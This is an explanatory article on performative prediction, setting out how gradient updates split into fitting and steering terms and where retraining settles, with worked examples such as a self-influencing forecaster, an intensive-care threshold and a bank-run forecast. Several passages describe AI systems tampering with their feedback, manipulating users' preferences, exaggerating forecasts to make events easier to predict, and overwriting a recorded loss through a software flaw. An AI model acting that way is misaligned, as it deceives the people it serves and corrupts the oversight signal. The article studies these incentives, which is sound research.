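# What a learning rule's updates reward and where they lead

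## What is the difference between what an update rewards and where updates lead?

A learning rule is the procedure a machine-learning system uses to turn data or feedback into changes in its own behaviour. It makes many small corrections, and its incentives can be described either by the behaviour the next correction makes more likely or by the behaviour the corrections eventually settle on. These are the same in textbook problems but can differ when the system affects the data it learns from. AI safety researchers care about the difference because it bears on whether training encourages a system to manipulate people or tamper with its own feedback.

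News recommendation is a common example, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses it throughout. Suppose engineers score a recommender by how often it correctly predicts which article a visitor will click. Its accuracy can rise because it has learned the visitors' tastes or because the visitors have become easier to predict. A site that runs inflammatory articles may keep readers with extreme views and lose moderate ones, which leaves a more uniform audience. The same readers may also stay while their interests change. People who have seen a fake news story tend to rate it as more accurate afterwards, and presumably become more likely to click on similar stories.

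Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a learner's input data that the learner's own outputs cause. A crash predictor trained on summer roads also faces a shift when it is used in snow, but its outputs did not cause that shift. Auto-induced shift can be beneficial. A system that warns drivers of an imminent collision changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts, which is its purpose. Chatbots also change the requests they receive. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a language model and its user as a two-sided system, in which the model's answers influence the tasks the user attempts next.

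### Steps, fixed points and optima

A recommender is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which mathematicians write together as θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) assigns a penalty to each data point z. Here the penalty grows with the gap between the predicted click and the real one. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the penalty would rise if each parameter rose slightly, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

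θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

where α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. One visitor's click is a noisy guide, so analysts average the step over all the visitors who might have turned up. That average is the expected update. Parameters at which it is zero are a fixed point, since the rule leaves them unchanged on average.

Suppose first that the recommender doesn't affect its readers. Then each θ has one average loss, and every expected step lowers it if the step is short enough. If the loss has a single valley, the bottom is the optimum and the only fixed point, and the steps lead toward it. A large neural network's loss has other flat places, but short expected steps still lower the same average loss that the engineers use to judge the result.

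This no longer holds when the recommender influences its readers, because θ then determines both the predictions and whom the recommender is predicting. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. The optimum is the θ with the lowest average loss on its own D(θ). An ordinary gradient step only improves the fit to data that have already arrived. The natural place for such steps to settle is a stable point, which is a model that fits the data from its own deployment at least as well as any other model would. In general, a stable point need not be an optimum, or vice versa, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A stable point is also much easier to recognise. An engineer can retrain on current data and see whether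 the model changes, whereas confirming an optimum requires knowing how every other model would have performed after deployment.

Perdomo and colleagues give a small example that can be solved exactly. A coin comes with a label X, either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin's probability of heads. When ε = 0, the stable point and the optimum are both θ = μ. Otherwise, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε).

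With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable point is 0.25. For a coin with label +1, the model then predicts heads with 75% probability, and heads comes up 75% of the time. At the optimum, which is one third, the model predicts about 83% while the true figure is about 77%. This forecast is wrong, but its average loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coin toward heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

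At θ = 0.3, which lies between 0.25 and the optimum, the expected step is proportional to μ − (1 − ε)θ, or 0.20 − 0.24. This is negative, so the step moves θ down toward 0.25 and away from the optimum. The step improves the fit to the current data, but redeployment changes the data, and the average loss afterward is slightly higher.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson show that ordinary gradient steps on observed outcomes move toward fixed points, while policy-gradient methods, which reinforce a prediction according to the score that followed it, move toward the optimum. Where training leads therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the objective. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) points out that repeated gradient descent may end far from the optimum or never converge when the usual mathematical assumptions fail.

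*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit where this happens. The unit gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts less than 70%, these patients get no extra care and most die, so gradient steps push the prediction up. Once it crosses 70%, they get the care and most live, so the steps push it back down. The prediction keeps hovering around the threshold. With small steps on a squared loss, the death rate averages about 70% over time, because the patients get extra care in some periods and not in others. The lowest expected squared error, 0.13, comes from predicting exactly 70%, which triggers no extra care, so 90% of the patients die. Gradient training never settles on that prediction. Predicting 90% would trigger the care and reduce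 deaths to 20%, but its expected squared error is 0.65.

### Two definitions of incentive

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, turns the two questions into formal definitions. The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a learning rule makes the well-scored ones more frequent. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state s. A supervisor's true approval of an action a in state s, written δ(s, a), already takes the action's long-term consequences into account. The agent receives only a recorded version of that approval, and some actions corrupt the record. The simplest example is pressing a button that adds points to the score. Tampering means raising the recorded feedback by interfering with the process that produces it.

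A learning rule has a convergence incentive for a policy π if the sequence of policies it produces converges to π with probability one. Its convergence incentives are aligned if that π is approval-optimal, meaning it earns the highest expected true approval in every state.

An update incentive concerns the next step. Let R(θ) be the expected true approval, in a given state, of the policy with parameters θ, and let θ̄ₜ₊₁ be the expected parameters after the next update. The rule has aligned update incentives if

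R(θ̄ₜ₊₁) ≥ R(θₜ)

for every state and every time t. On average, in other words, no update ever lowers true approval anywhere.

This condition averages over chance, so one unlucky step toward the button does not violate it. But it must hold in every state, so a step that improves a thousand states and worsens one does violate it. That is hard for a neural network to satisfy, because the same parameters affect its behavior in every state. The condition also measures improvement by the true approval, which the agent never sees. Researchers can therefore prove that it holds, or check it in a simulation where they know δ, but they cannot infer it from the agent's rising score.

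Neither definition implies the other. A rule that never changes the parameters passes the update test, because approval never falls, but it leaves the agent as bad as it was at the start. The convergence definition doesn't constrain any finite stretch of training, so a rule could make tampering more likely for its first million steps and still converge to an approval-optimal policy. Real training runs stop after finitely many steps, so a guarantee about the limit is less reassuring than it sounds. The intensive-care predictor's rule has no limit, so it incentivises no policy under the convergence definition, although each of its steps has a clear direction.

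### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues use a different division, with three terms that are also needed for the later literature on influence. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

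In the news example, an incentive to drive some readers away is present as soon as some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. It can stay hidden from a myopic recommender, which gets credit only for the immediate click and not for who comes back tomorrow. *Partial Agency*, an essay on such myopia, makes the same point about supervised learning, where a gradient step does not specially favour an answer for making later questions easier. The incentive may be revealed if engineers add an outer loop that compares whole recommenders by their results and copies the winners, as Krueger and colleagues found in simulations. A recommender pursues the incentive when it shows moderate readers the articles that make them leave. It may not pursue a revealed incentive if working out which articles repel which readers is too hard, or if simply predicting clicks accurately is rewarded more.

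The score and the world determine whether an incentive is present, so we can establish this without knowing the learning rule. The learning rule determines whether the incentive is revealed, which is the closest of the three ideas to a convergence incentive. Whether the incentive is pursued depends on the particular trained system. Good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence that an incentive is hidden, since the system may not have learned enough to exploit it.

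### Influence without an incentive

Removing a system's incentive to influence people is different from giving it an incentive to leave them as they are. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer removing the incentive, because people change their minds for good reasons too, such as a sound argument or new evidence. A recommender that was rewarded for keeping its readers' opinions constant would gain by hiding a persuasive correction from them.

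An agent that isn't rewarded for influencing people may still influence them as a side effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) trains agents to ignore any reward they gain by way of people's preferences, but acknowledges that such agents may still shift those preferences systematically. The method makes people safe only if their preferences are also stable, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare stable preferences to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this way, and they call proving stability an open challenge.

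People's preferences may not be so stable. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a recommender that assumes users' preferences are fixed when they actually respond to what it shows, and treats the resulting drift as an unintended consequence. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a platform retrains a generative model on the outputs its users picked, and the users' preferences gradually move toward whatever the model produces. Nothing in either set-up rewards the system for changing preferences. The loop can still reach a stable point, and the data will then look fine. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) likens stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

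Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders that train on long-run results, by contrast, have a direct incentive to make users easier to satisfy.

The direction of the updates and the harmfulness of the end point therefore vary separately, which gives the four cases below. Mathematics can determine the direction, but people have to judge whether an end point is harmful.

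| | End point harmless | End point harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Updates push toward influence** | Training rewards tampering for a while on the way to a policy that does none, so the danger lies in the middle of training or in stopping early. | A recommender that trains on long-run engagement gets credit for making readers easier to satisfy, and ends up doing so. |
| **Updates do not push toward influence** | A weather model learns from skies it cannot change and ends at the most accurate forecast. | A recommender that treats tastes as fixed gets no credit for shifting them, shifts them anyway, and settles on readers with narrower interests. |

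## When does a gradient step contain a push to change the data?

An ordinary gradient step can move a forecast away from its optimum, as it did with the coin, because the step follows only part of the slope. Researchers call a model's average loss on the data from its own deployment the performative risk:

L(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz

Here p_θ(z) is the probability density of the data point z under D(θ). Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two integrals:

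∇L(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z) dz

The integral containing ∇p_θ is awkward, because ∇p_θ is not a probability density and nobody can draw samples from it. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p solves this by turning both integrals into averages over data from the current model:

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

The average of ∇ℓ is the fitting term, and the average containing ∇log p_θ is the steering term. The names follow Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between two ways to predict well. Learning improves the fit to present conditions, while steering moves the data to a distribution that permits a smaller loss.

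An engineer can compute the fitting term from a batch of data and the loss function. The steering term also requires knowing how much a small change in the parameters would have changed the probability of each data point. Data from a single deployment don't contain that information.

The steering term is easier to interpret if we subtract the average loss from ℓ, as Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026) do in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*. The term becomes E[(ℓ − ℓ̄) ∇log p_θ(z)]. Its value doesn't change, because probabilities always sum to one and so ∇log p_θ(z) averages to zero. A step against this term makes data with below-average loss more common and data with above-average loss rarer. In the news example, the step favours readers whose clicks are easy to predict. If θ has no influence on the data, the term is zero.

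A steering term can also be harmless, or even necessary. Hamaguchi and colleagues describe a seller who sets profit margins to maximise expected profit. With sales held constant, a higher margin always means more profit, so the fitting term alone keeps raising prices. The steering term accounts for the customers who stop buying when prices rise.

### A forecaster that moves the event

The following forecaster is invented for illustration. It publishes a probability p that some event will happen, and publication moves the true probability to

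f(p) = ½ + α(p − ½)

where α measures the strength of the influence. At α = 0 the event is a fair coin whatever the forecaster publishes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ran simulations with functions of this kind, allowing the honest forecast to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The forecaster earns the quadratic score, which is one minus twice the squared error. This scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that if the true probability is q and the report cannot affect it, reporting q earns a higher expected score than any other report. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, is also strictly proper. The guarantee requires that the report not affect the true probability, but here it does unless α = 0.

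Let x = p − ½ be the distance of the report from one half, and y = f(p) − ½ the distance of the truth. The expected score is

½ + 4xy − 2x²

Each step moves the forecaster's report in the direction that raises its score. Differentiating the score with respect to x while holding the truth y constant gives the fitting term, 4(y − x), which equals 4(α − 1)x because y = αx. Holding the scored report constant and letting the truth respond gives the steering term, 4αx. Their sum is (8α − 4)x, the slope of the full score ½ + (4α − 2)x². A positive multiple of x pushes the report toward 0 or 1, and a negative multiple pulls it back toward ½.

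| α | Fitting term | Steering term | Full slope | Report with the best score | Where the fitting term alone leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2.4x | 1.6x | −0.8x | 50%, which is true | 50% |
| 0.8 | −0.8x | 3.2x | 2.4x | 0% or 100%, when the truth is 10% or 90% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2x | 6x | 8x | 0% or 100%, which is true | 0% or 100% |

At α = 0.4 the optimum is the honest report of 50%, but at every other report the steering term points away from 50%, toward a more predictable event. When a forecaster reports 70%, the steering term is +0.32 and the fitting term is −0.48. The full gradient therefore contains a push to influence the event throughout training, although the fitting term always outweighs it.

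At α = 0.8 the steering term is larger, and the best strategy is to report certainty. Reporting 100% raises the true probability to 90% and gets an expected score of 0.8, while honestly reporting 50% gets 0.5. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues explain this in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) by splitting the expected squared error into the forecaster's error, (x − y)², and the uncertainty of the event, ¼ − y², where x is the forecast and y the true probability, both measured from 50%. Reporting 100% adds 0.01 of error but cuts the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09. In their more general model of the same situation, the optimum jumps to certainty once α reaches ½. A learner that follows only the fitting term still returns to 50%.

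At α = 1.5 the formula for f can give values below 0 or above 1, so we cap it at 0 and 1. The terms in the table apply to reports between one sixth and five sixths, where the cap has no effect. The event's probability now moves more than the report does. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the event happens 65% of the time. A fitting step raises the report toward 65%, which makes the event more likely still, and the process continues until the forecaster reports 100% and is right. Between 0% and 100%, only a report of exactly 50% would stay where it is. The forecaster ends up with the greatest possible influence on the event, though no update gave it any credit for influencing it.

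### Why honest reports are rarely optimal

At α = 0.4, the optimum is honest because the example is symmetric. Suppose the influence is just as strong but the honest forecast is 60%, so that f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6). Tsoy and colleagues' formulas then put the optimum at 80%, but the true probability at that forecast is 68%.

The same reason applies to any differentiable proper score. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report p, and let g be the slope of G. Treutlein and Hudson show that the fitting term for a two-outcome forecast is g′(p)(f(p) − p), which is zero when the report is accurate. The steering term is g(p)f′(p), so an honest report between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if g or f′ is zero there. With the quadratic score, g is zero at ½, which is why the honest report was optimal in the symmetric example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth f is drawn at random,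 under mild conditions, the probability that an honest report between 0 and 1 is optimal is zero. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random influence functions, the optimal forecast was on average 0.10 from the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

A better scoring rule can only partly fix this. At an optimum inside the range, the two terms cancel, so the error p − f(p) equals f′(p)g(p)/g′(p). A score whose slope g grows exponentially keeps the ratio g/g′ small everywhere. With two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use such scores to bring the optimal report as close to the truth as they like. But the penalties then vary enormously, and a model trained on them might predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small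 for every f of a given strength. Changing the learning rule to drop the steering term avoids the problem, because an accurate report then leaves nothing to correct.

But dropping the term doesn't always reduce influence. Tsoy and colleagues find that the optimal forecast can shift the outcome less than a naive one when people react against the forecast, as drivers do when they crowd onto a road that an app calls clear. Suppose a road would be clear 60% of the time without any forecast, and α = −0.4 in their model. A forecaster who publishes the past figure of 60% attracts enough drivers that the road is clear only 52% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 53%, and it leaves the road clear about 55% of the time.

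### Rules that leave the steering term out

Repeated gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step after each deployment, estimates only the fitting term. Each outcome is already a recorded number, such as 1 for a click, when the gradient is computed, so its derivative is zero. If the illustrative forecaster publishes 70% and the event happens, the update raises the report because 70% was too low. The calculation doesn't include how the report affected the event.

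Programmers can produce the same effect deliberately with a stop-gradient (called "detach" in the software library PyTorch), an operation that passes a value through unchanged but gives it a derivative of zero. *Storchastic* (2021) writes it as ⊥, with ∇⊥(x) = 0. No ordinary function equals its input and has zero slope everywhere, so Treutlein and Hudson treat the symbol as a notational convention. In this notation, a forecaster trained on sampled outcomes follows the slope of S(p, ⊥f(p)), where S is the expected score, and removing the ⊥ restores the steering term.

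Performative gradient descent estimates both terms. Izzo, Ying and Zou introduced it in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, and it works as follows:

1. Take several ordinary fitting steps, deploying each new model.
2. From each deployment's data, estimate the features of the distribution that respond to the model, such as its mean.
3. Compare the changes in those features with the changes in the parameters, which estimates how the data respond.
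4. Use this estimate to compute the steering term, add it to the fitting term, and take a step. Then repeat from step 2.

If the forecaster in the example publishes 60% and then 62%, and the event's frequency moves from 58% to 59.6%, dividing the change in frequency by the change in forecast gives α, which is 0.8. The method doesn't require knowing α in advance, but it does require knowing the general form of the distribution.

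In one test problem, the loss is zθ and the average of z is a₁θ + a₀. The fitting term is a₁θ + a₀ and the steering term is a₁θ. If repeated gradient descent converges inside the allowed range, it settles at −a₀/a₁, twice the optimal value of −a₀/(2a₁). Performative gradient descent reaches the optimum. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, reports that this method often outperforms methods that aim for stable points.

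Estimating the steering term requires experiments on the population. Hamaguchi and colleagues note that the original guarantees mainly cover a single quantity with a bell-shaped distribution and fixed variance. Their own method works under much weaker assumptions, but its basic version deploys two slightly altered models for every parameter at every step, so a model with a thousand parameters would need two thousand extra deployments per step. They also offer a variant that needs fewer samples. Engineers are unlikely to build this into a large system by accident, but several common training methods include the effect of steering without estimating it separately.

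### Rules that include it

A policy gradient is the most important of these methods. The forecaster draws its report at random from a policy π_θ, observes the score, and makes that report more likely in proportion to the score:

∇E[S(p, outcome)] = E[S(p, outcome) ∇log π_θ(p)]

Each report the forecaster tries affects the outcome used to score it, so the score combines credit for accuracy with credit for changing the event's probability. Suppose the illustrative forecaster tries reports of 60% and 70%. At α = 0.8 their expected scores are 0.512 and 0.548, so the updates favour 70%, although the event then happens only 66% of the time. At α = 0.4 the scores are 0.496 and 0.484, so the updates favour 60%. The forecaster can learn this without knowing f, just by trying different reports and receiving the score for each.

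Learning a value for each possible report has the same effect. Treutlein and Hudson describe a learner that makes random predictions and records the average score for each. Its estimate for each report converges to that report's score on the outcomes it brings about. At α = 0.8, the values would be 0.5 for a report of 50% and 0.8 for a report of 100%. A learner that chooses the report with the highest value then reports certainty.

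Engineers can also build a model of how people respond and differentiate through it. *DiCE* (2018) describes two ways to take a gradient through random data. One uses ∇log p, as in the steering term above. The other writes each data point as a fixed function of θ and random noise, then applies the chain rule through that function. With a learned, differentiable model of the users, a computer can apply the chain rule from the recommender's parameters through the articles it shows and the users' reactions to the loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this yields the full performative gradient, which can be used to find the optimum. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on their past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They used it to detect and penalise unwanted shifts, but an optimiser could use the same predictions to find shifts that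 reduce its loss.

Whether the illustrative forecaster exaggerates depends on how accurately its learned model predicts people's reactions. If the true α is 0.8 but the model estimates 0.4, the forecaster follows the wrong gradient and returns to the honest report. With a better model, it would exaggerate. Placing a stop-gradient after the model's output would remove the push in either case.

### The data must also respond

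A policy gradient contains a push to change the data only if the data can change. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 7,076 resolved questions about news events. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and the updates reinforced those that scored better than the group average. All eight were scored against the same recorded outcome, so no forecast could gain by influencing it. Training with the quadratic score cut the average squared error on new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. *AlphaBet* (2026) also trains forecasting agents on resolved questions, and proves that honest forecasts are optimal if no information about the outcomes leaks into the agents' sources.

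Neither result would carry over to training on live forecasts that the public reads and acts on. Even with the same learning rule, the forecasts would affect the outcomes, and the updates would reward forecasts that made events more predictable.

Turtel and colleagues also found that five scoring rules with the same honest optimum produced differently calibrated forecasters after 200 training steps. One reason may be that the factor g′(p) in the fitting term differs between scores, so the same error leads to a larger correction under one score than under another.

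A language model trained on fixed questions can still have a steering incentive if it is scored on predictions about its own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and its confidence that the answer was correct. The model's choice of answer determines its chance of being correct. Under a squared penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right incurs an average penalty of at least 0.24, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero incurs none. The model could therefore become perfectly calibrated by always giving answers of the second kind.

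Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer. If an answer has probability c of being right and the model honestly states that confidence, the expected reward is c − c(1 − c), or c². This increases with c, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most. The same bonus doesn't work with the logarithmic score, because that score's penalties are unbounded. An honest 50% answer would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and honestly given no confidence. On questions that require combining several passages of text, the combined reward reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% for training on correctness alone. This system had a steering term, and the bonus made it favour useful answers.

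### Demski's argument about supervised learning

The calculations so far concern a single prediction and its outcome. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency* considers influence from one example to the next. A supervised learner, which trains on questions with known answers, might be able to answer one question in a way that makes a later question easier. This manipulative answer lowers the total loss if it reduces accuracy slightly now and improves it a lot later. Demski argues that gradient training would still do little to reinforce it.

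The argument depends on which parts of the network get credit. The gradient on the early question weakens whatever produced the less accurate answer. The gradient on the later question strengthens whatever produced the good answer, but gives no special credit to the internal patterns that made the question easy. Neither gradient includes the steering term that would connect the two examples, which is the derivative of the later loss through the earlier answer's effect on the later question. Reinforcement learning often supplies this term, because many of its methods credit an action with rewards that arrive afterwards.

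Demski allows one exception, when the same internal structure both causes the easier question and exploits it, because the credit for the later answer then also strengthens the manipulation. He considers this fragile because other structures, which he calls parasites, can exploit the easier question without incurring the loss from the manipulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manipulation adds 1 unit of loss and the easier question later reduces loss by 5. A structure that does both jobs alone has a net gain of 4. If ten structures, including the manipulating one, exploit the question equally well and split the credit, the manipulating one gains 0.5 and loses 1, so training gradually weakens it.

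The illustrative forecaster has one adjustable number, which both moves the event and fits the result, so no parasite can separate the two. That is how ordinary fitting steps can carry it to certainty at α = 1.5. A large network has far more room for separate structures, but nobody in the discussion measured how often its structures overlap. Demski labelled the essay "very rough intuitions" and asked whether the argument could be formalised. The two-term gradient formalises it for the expected step. A rule without the steering term gives no credit for changing the data, but manipulation could still become more common, since a fitting step can strengthen it as a side effect.

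One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that supervised learning treats its examples as independent draws and so cannot represent one answer affecting the next question. Demski at first agreed, then decided that independence was not the relevant factor. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and its record, without assuming independent data. Suppose the leading hypothesis makes manipulative predictions that simplify the later data. A rival hypothesis can predict the simplified data equally well without having sacrificed accuracy on the earlier predictions. The rival gains weight until the leading hypothesis has too little influence to manipulate the data. On this account, what matters is whether the rule tracks which hypothesis caused the data, and Solomonoff induction does not.

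Another commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms would favour manipulation because they select whole models that do well over time. Demski doubted that the effect would last, since late mutations could remove the manipulative behaviour. The commenter later withdrew the argument because it seemed incorrect.

Demski accepted Wei Dai's objection that a model could manipulate its current answer's score without affecting any later question. If training produced a model that aimed to reduce the loss recorded in the computer's memory, it might output a string that exploits a software flaw and overwrites the record. Evan Hubinger replied that training was more likely to produce simpler goals, a dispute about which goals trained models learn. Demski conceded that giving no credit for later effects is a weaker condition than optimising only the fit between predictions and the world. His argument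 does not rule out tampering with the current score, because such tampering needs no credit from later examples.

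## Where do updates end up when they ignore their own influence?

Ordinary gradient steps and full retraining don't reward a model for changing its data, but the model may change it anyway. This is how the forecaster in the previous section drifted to certainty when the event's probability moved more than the forecast did. Where such updates end up depends mainly on how strongly the world responds to the model, and sometimes on where training began.

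Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both range from 0 to 1, and plot the outcome against the forecast. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, where outcome equals forecast, and ends on or below it. It must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. This argument doesn't show that a learning rule will find an accurate forecast, or that the resulting outcome would be desirable.

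### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues analyse a simple routine. Engineers deploy a model, collect the data it gives rise to, fit the best model to those data, deploy that one, and repeat. Whether the routine settles depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work (amount moved times distance) that turns one into the other.
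- γ, the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss curves. At a distance m from the best parameters, the slope is at least γm, so there is a single valley with no flat floor.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the gradient changes when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.

Retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Suppose two deployed models are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the average gradients at any given parameters differ by at most βεd. At the best fit to the first model's data, the average gradient is zero on those data and therefore at most βεd in size on the second model's data. The gradient's size is at least γ times the distance to the minimum, so the two best fits are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, all starting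 models converge to the same point.

For the coin in the first section, γ and β are both 2, so the factor is ε, which was 0.2. A model that starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable point at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for a single gradient step per deployment, with a stricter limit on ε and a limit on the step size.

None of the three conditions can be dropped. The intensive-care predictor in the first section never settles because its patients' risk jumps at the 70% threshold, so no finite ε describes the response. Retraining can also fail without strong convexity. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. The best parameter is −1 when the outcome is positive and +1 when it is negative, so the model jumps between them however small ε is.

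Their other main result is that a stable point and an optimum are at most 2L_zε/γ apart, where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If an optimum is a distance d from the stable point, the change in the data can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. But its loss on the stable point's data is higher than the stable point's by at least (γ/2)d². Since an optimum's total loss can't exceed the stable point's, d can be no more than 2L_zε/γ. For the coin, if the forecasts have to be valid probabilities, L_z is 1 and the limit is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

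These guarantees don't apply to large neural networks, because their loss isn't strongly convex. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a weaker result by Li and Wai for smooth losses of any shape, in which the updates reach parameters where the average gradient on the model's own data is close to zero. Such a model has nearly stopped changing, but a different model might fit the same data much better. The survey also covers populations whose data depend on earlier data as well as on the current model. Retraining still converges under similar conditions, but the upper limit on the distance grows to 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)). When several companies retrain on one shared population, the process can become chaotic.

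### A stable model can have the worst possible score

The limit of 2L_zε/γ is reassuring only when it is small compared with the range of possible models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the model with the highest performative risk. In this example, the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and the data point z always equals εθ.

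In an invented example of the formula, a newspaper publishes θ units of local news, between 0 and 10, and readers' interest in local news is z. The newspaper earns θz and has costs of θ²/2, so β and γ are both 1. Interest depends on coverage, with z = 0.75θ.

Suppose the newspaper starts with local coverage at θ = 1, so interest is 0.75 and profit is 0.25. The editors treat that interest as fixed and calculate that cutting coverage to 0.75 would raise profit to 0.281. After they make the cut, interest falls to 0.5625 and profit is only 0.141. The next round of retraining cuts coverage to 0.5625, and profit falls to 0.079. Each decision is correct for the data available, but repeating the process drives both local coverage and interest in it to zero. Once readers have responded, profit is θ²/4, so this is the worst possible outcome. The best is θ = 10, with a profit of 25.

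The sensitivity of 0.75 is below γ/β, which is 1, so retraining converges. But it is above γ/(2β), which is 0.5, where the performative risk in this example changes from convex to concave. For sensitivities between these two values, retraining converges to the point where the performative risk is highest. The limit on the distance is 15, which is too large to be useful because the whole range of θ is only 10. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex below γ/(2β), provided that the data produced by a blend of two models never has a higher loss than the same blend of the two models' data.

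Convexity doesn't guarantee that the stable point is close to optimal either. In another of their examples, the outcome has a fixed average μ, but its standard deviation is ε times the forecast, so higher forecasts make outcomes more erratic. The loss is half the squared error. With μ = 10 and ε = 1, the stable forecast is 10, with an expected loss of 50, while the optimal forecast is 5, with an expected loss of 25. The gap in expected loss grows with the square of μ, so it can be arbitrarily large.

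The stable forecast in this example is "bad" in that it scores poorly, but it is right on average. The optimal forecast, like the coin's, scores better only because it makes the outcome easier to predict. In the newspaper story, the score measures what the owners care about, so the poor score is a real loss.

Miller and colleagues also describe a self-fulfilling case in which the average outcome always equals the prediction. Every model is then stable, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

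Their simulations compare ordinary stochastic gradient steps with methods that take the model's influence into account. In a regression problem with weak influence (ε = 0.01), the ordinary steps came close to the optimum. With strong influence (ε = 100), they made no progress, while a method that first estimated the response and then optimised against it worked about as well as it had under weak influence. In a lending market where applicants adjust their finances to suit the bank's model, ordinary steps gave significantly lower accuracy even when the applicants' response was very weak.

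Kehrenberg and colleagues report that real-world experiments remain rare. One reason is that people respond slowly; loan applicants, for example, may take years to change their finances. Most researchers therefore add an invented response to a real dataset. The theory shows which failures are possible, but there is little evidence about how common they are.

### Which forecast comes true

The convergence theorem guarantees a single stable point. When people respond strongly, there can be several, and they may differ a great deal in how much harm they do. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

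f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The true probability equals the forecast at 10%, 60% and 90%, because the last term is zero there. It is lower than the forecast between 10% and 60%, and higher between 60% and 90%.

Suppose the AI retrains fully after each forecast, so that each new forecast equals the true probability that the last one produced. If the first forecast is 55%, later forecasts fall to 45% after five rounds and 22% after ten, and settle at 10%. If the first forecast is 65%, they rise to 72% after five rounds and 83% after ten, and settle at 90%. This ten-point difference in the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

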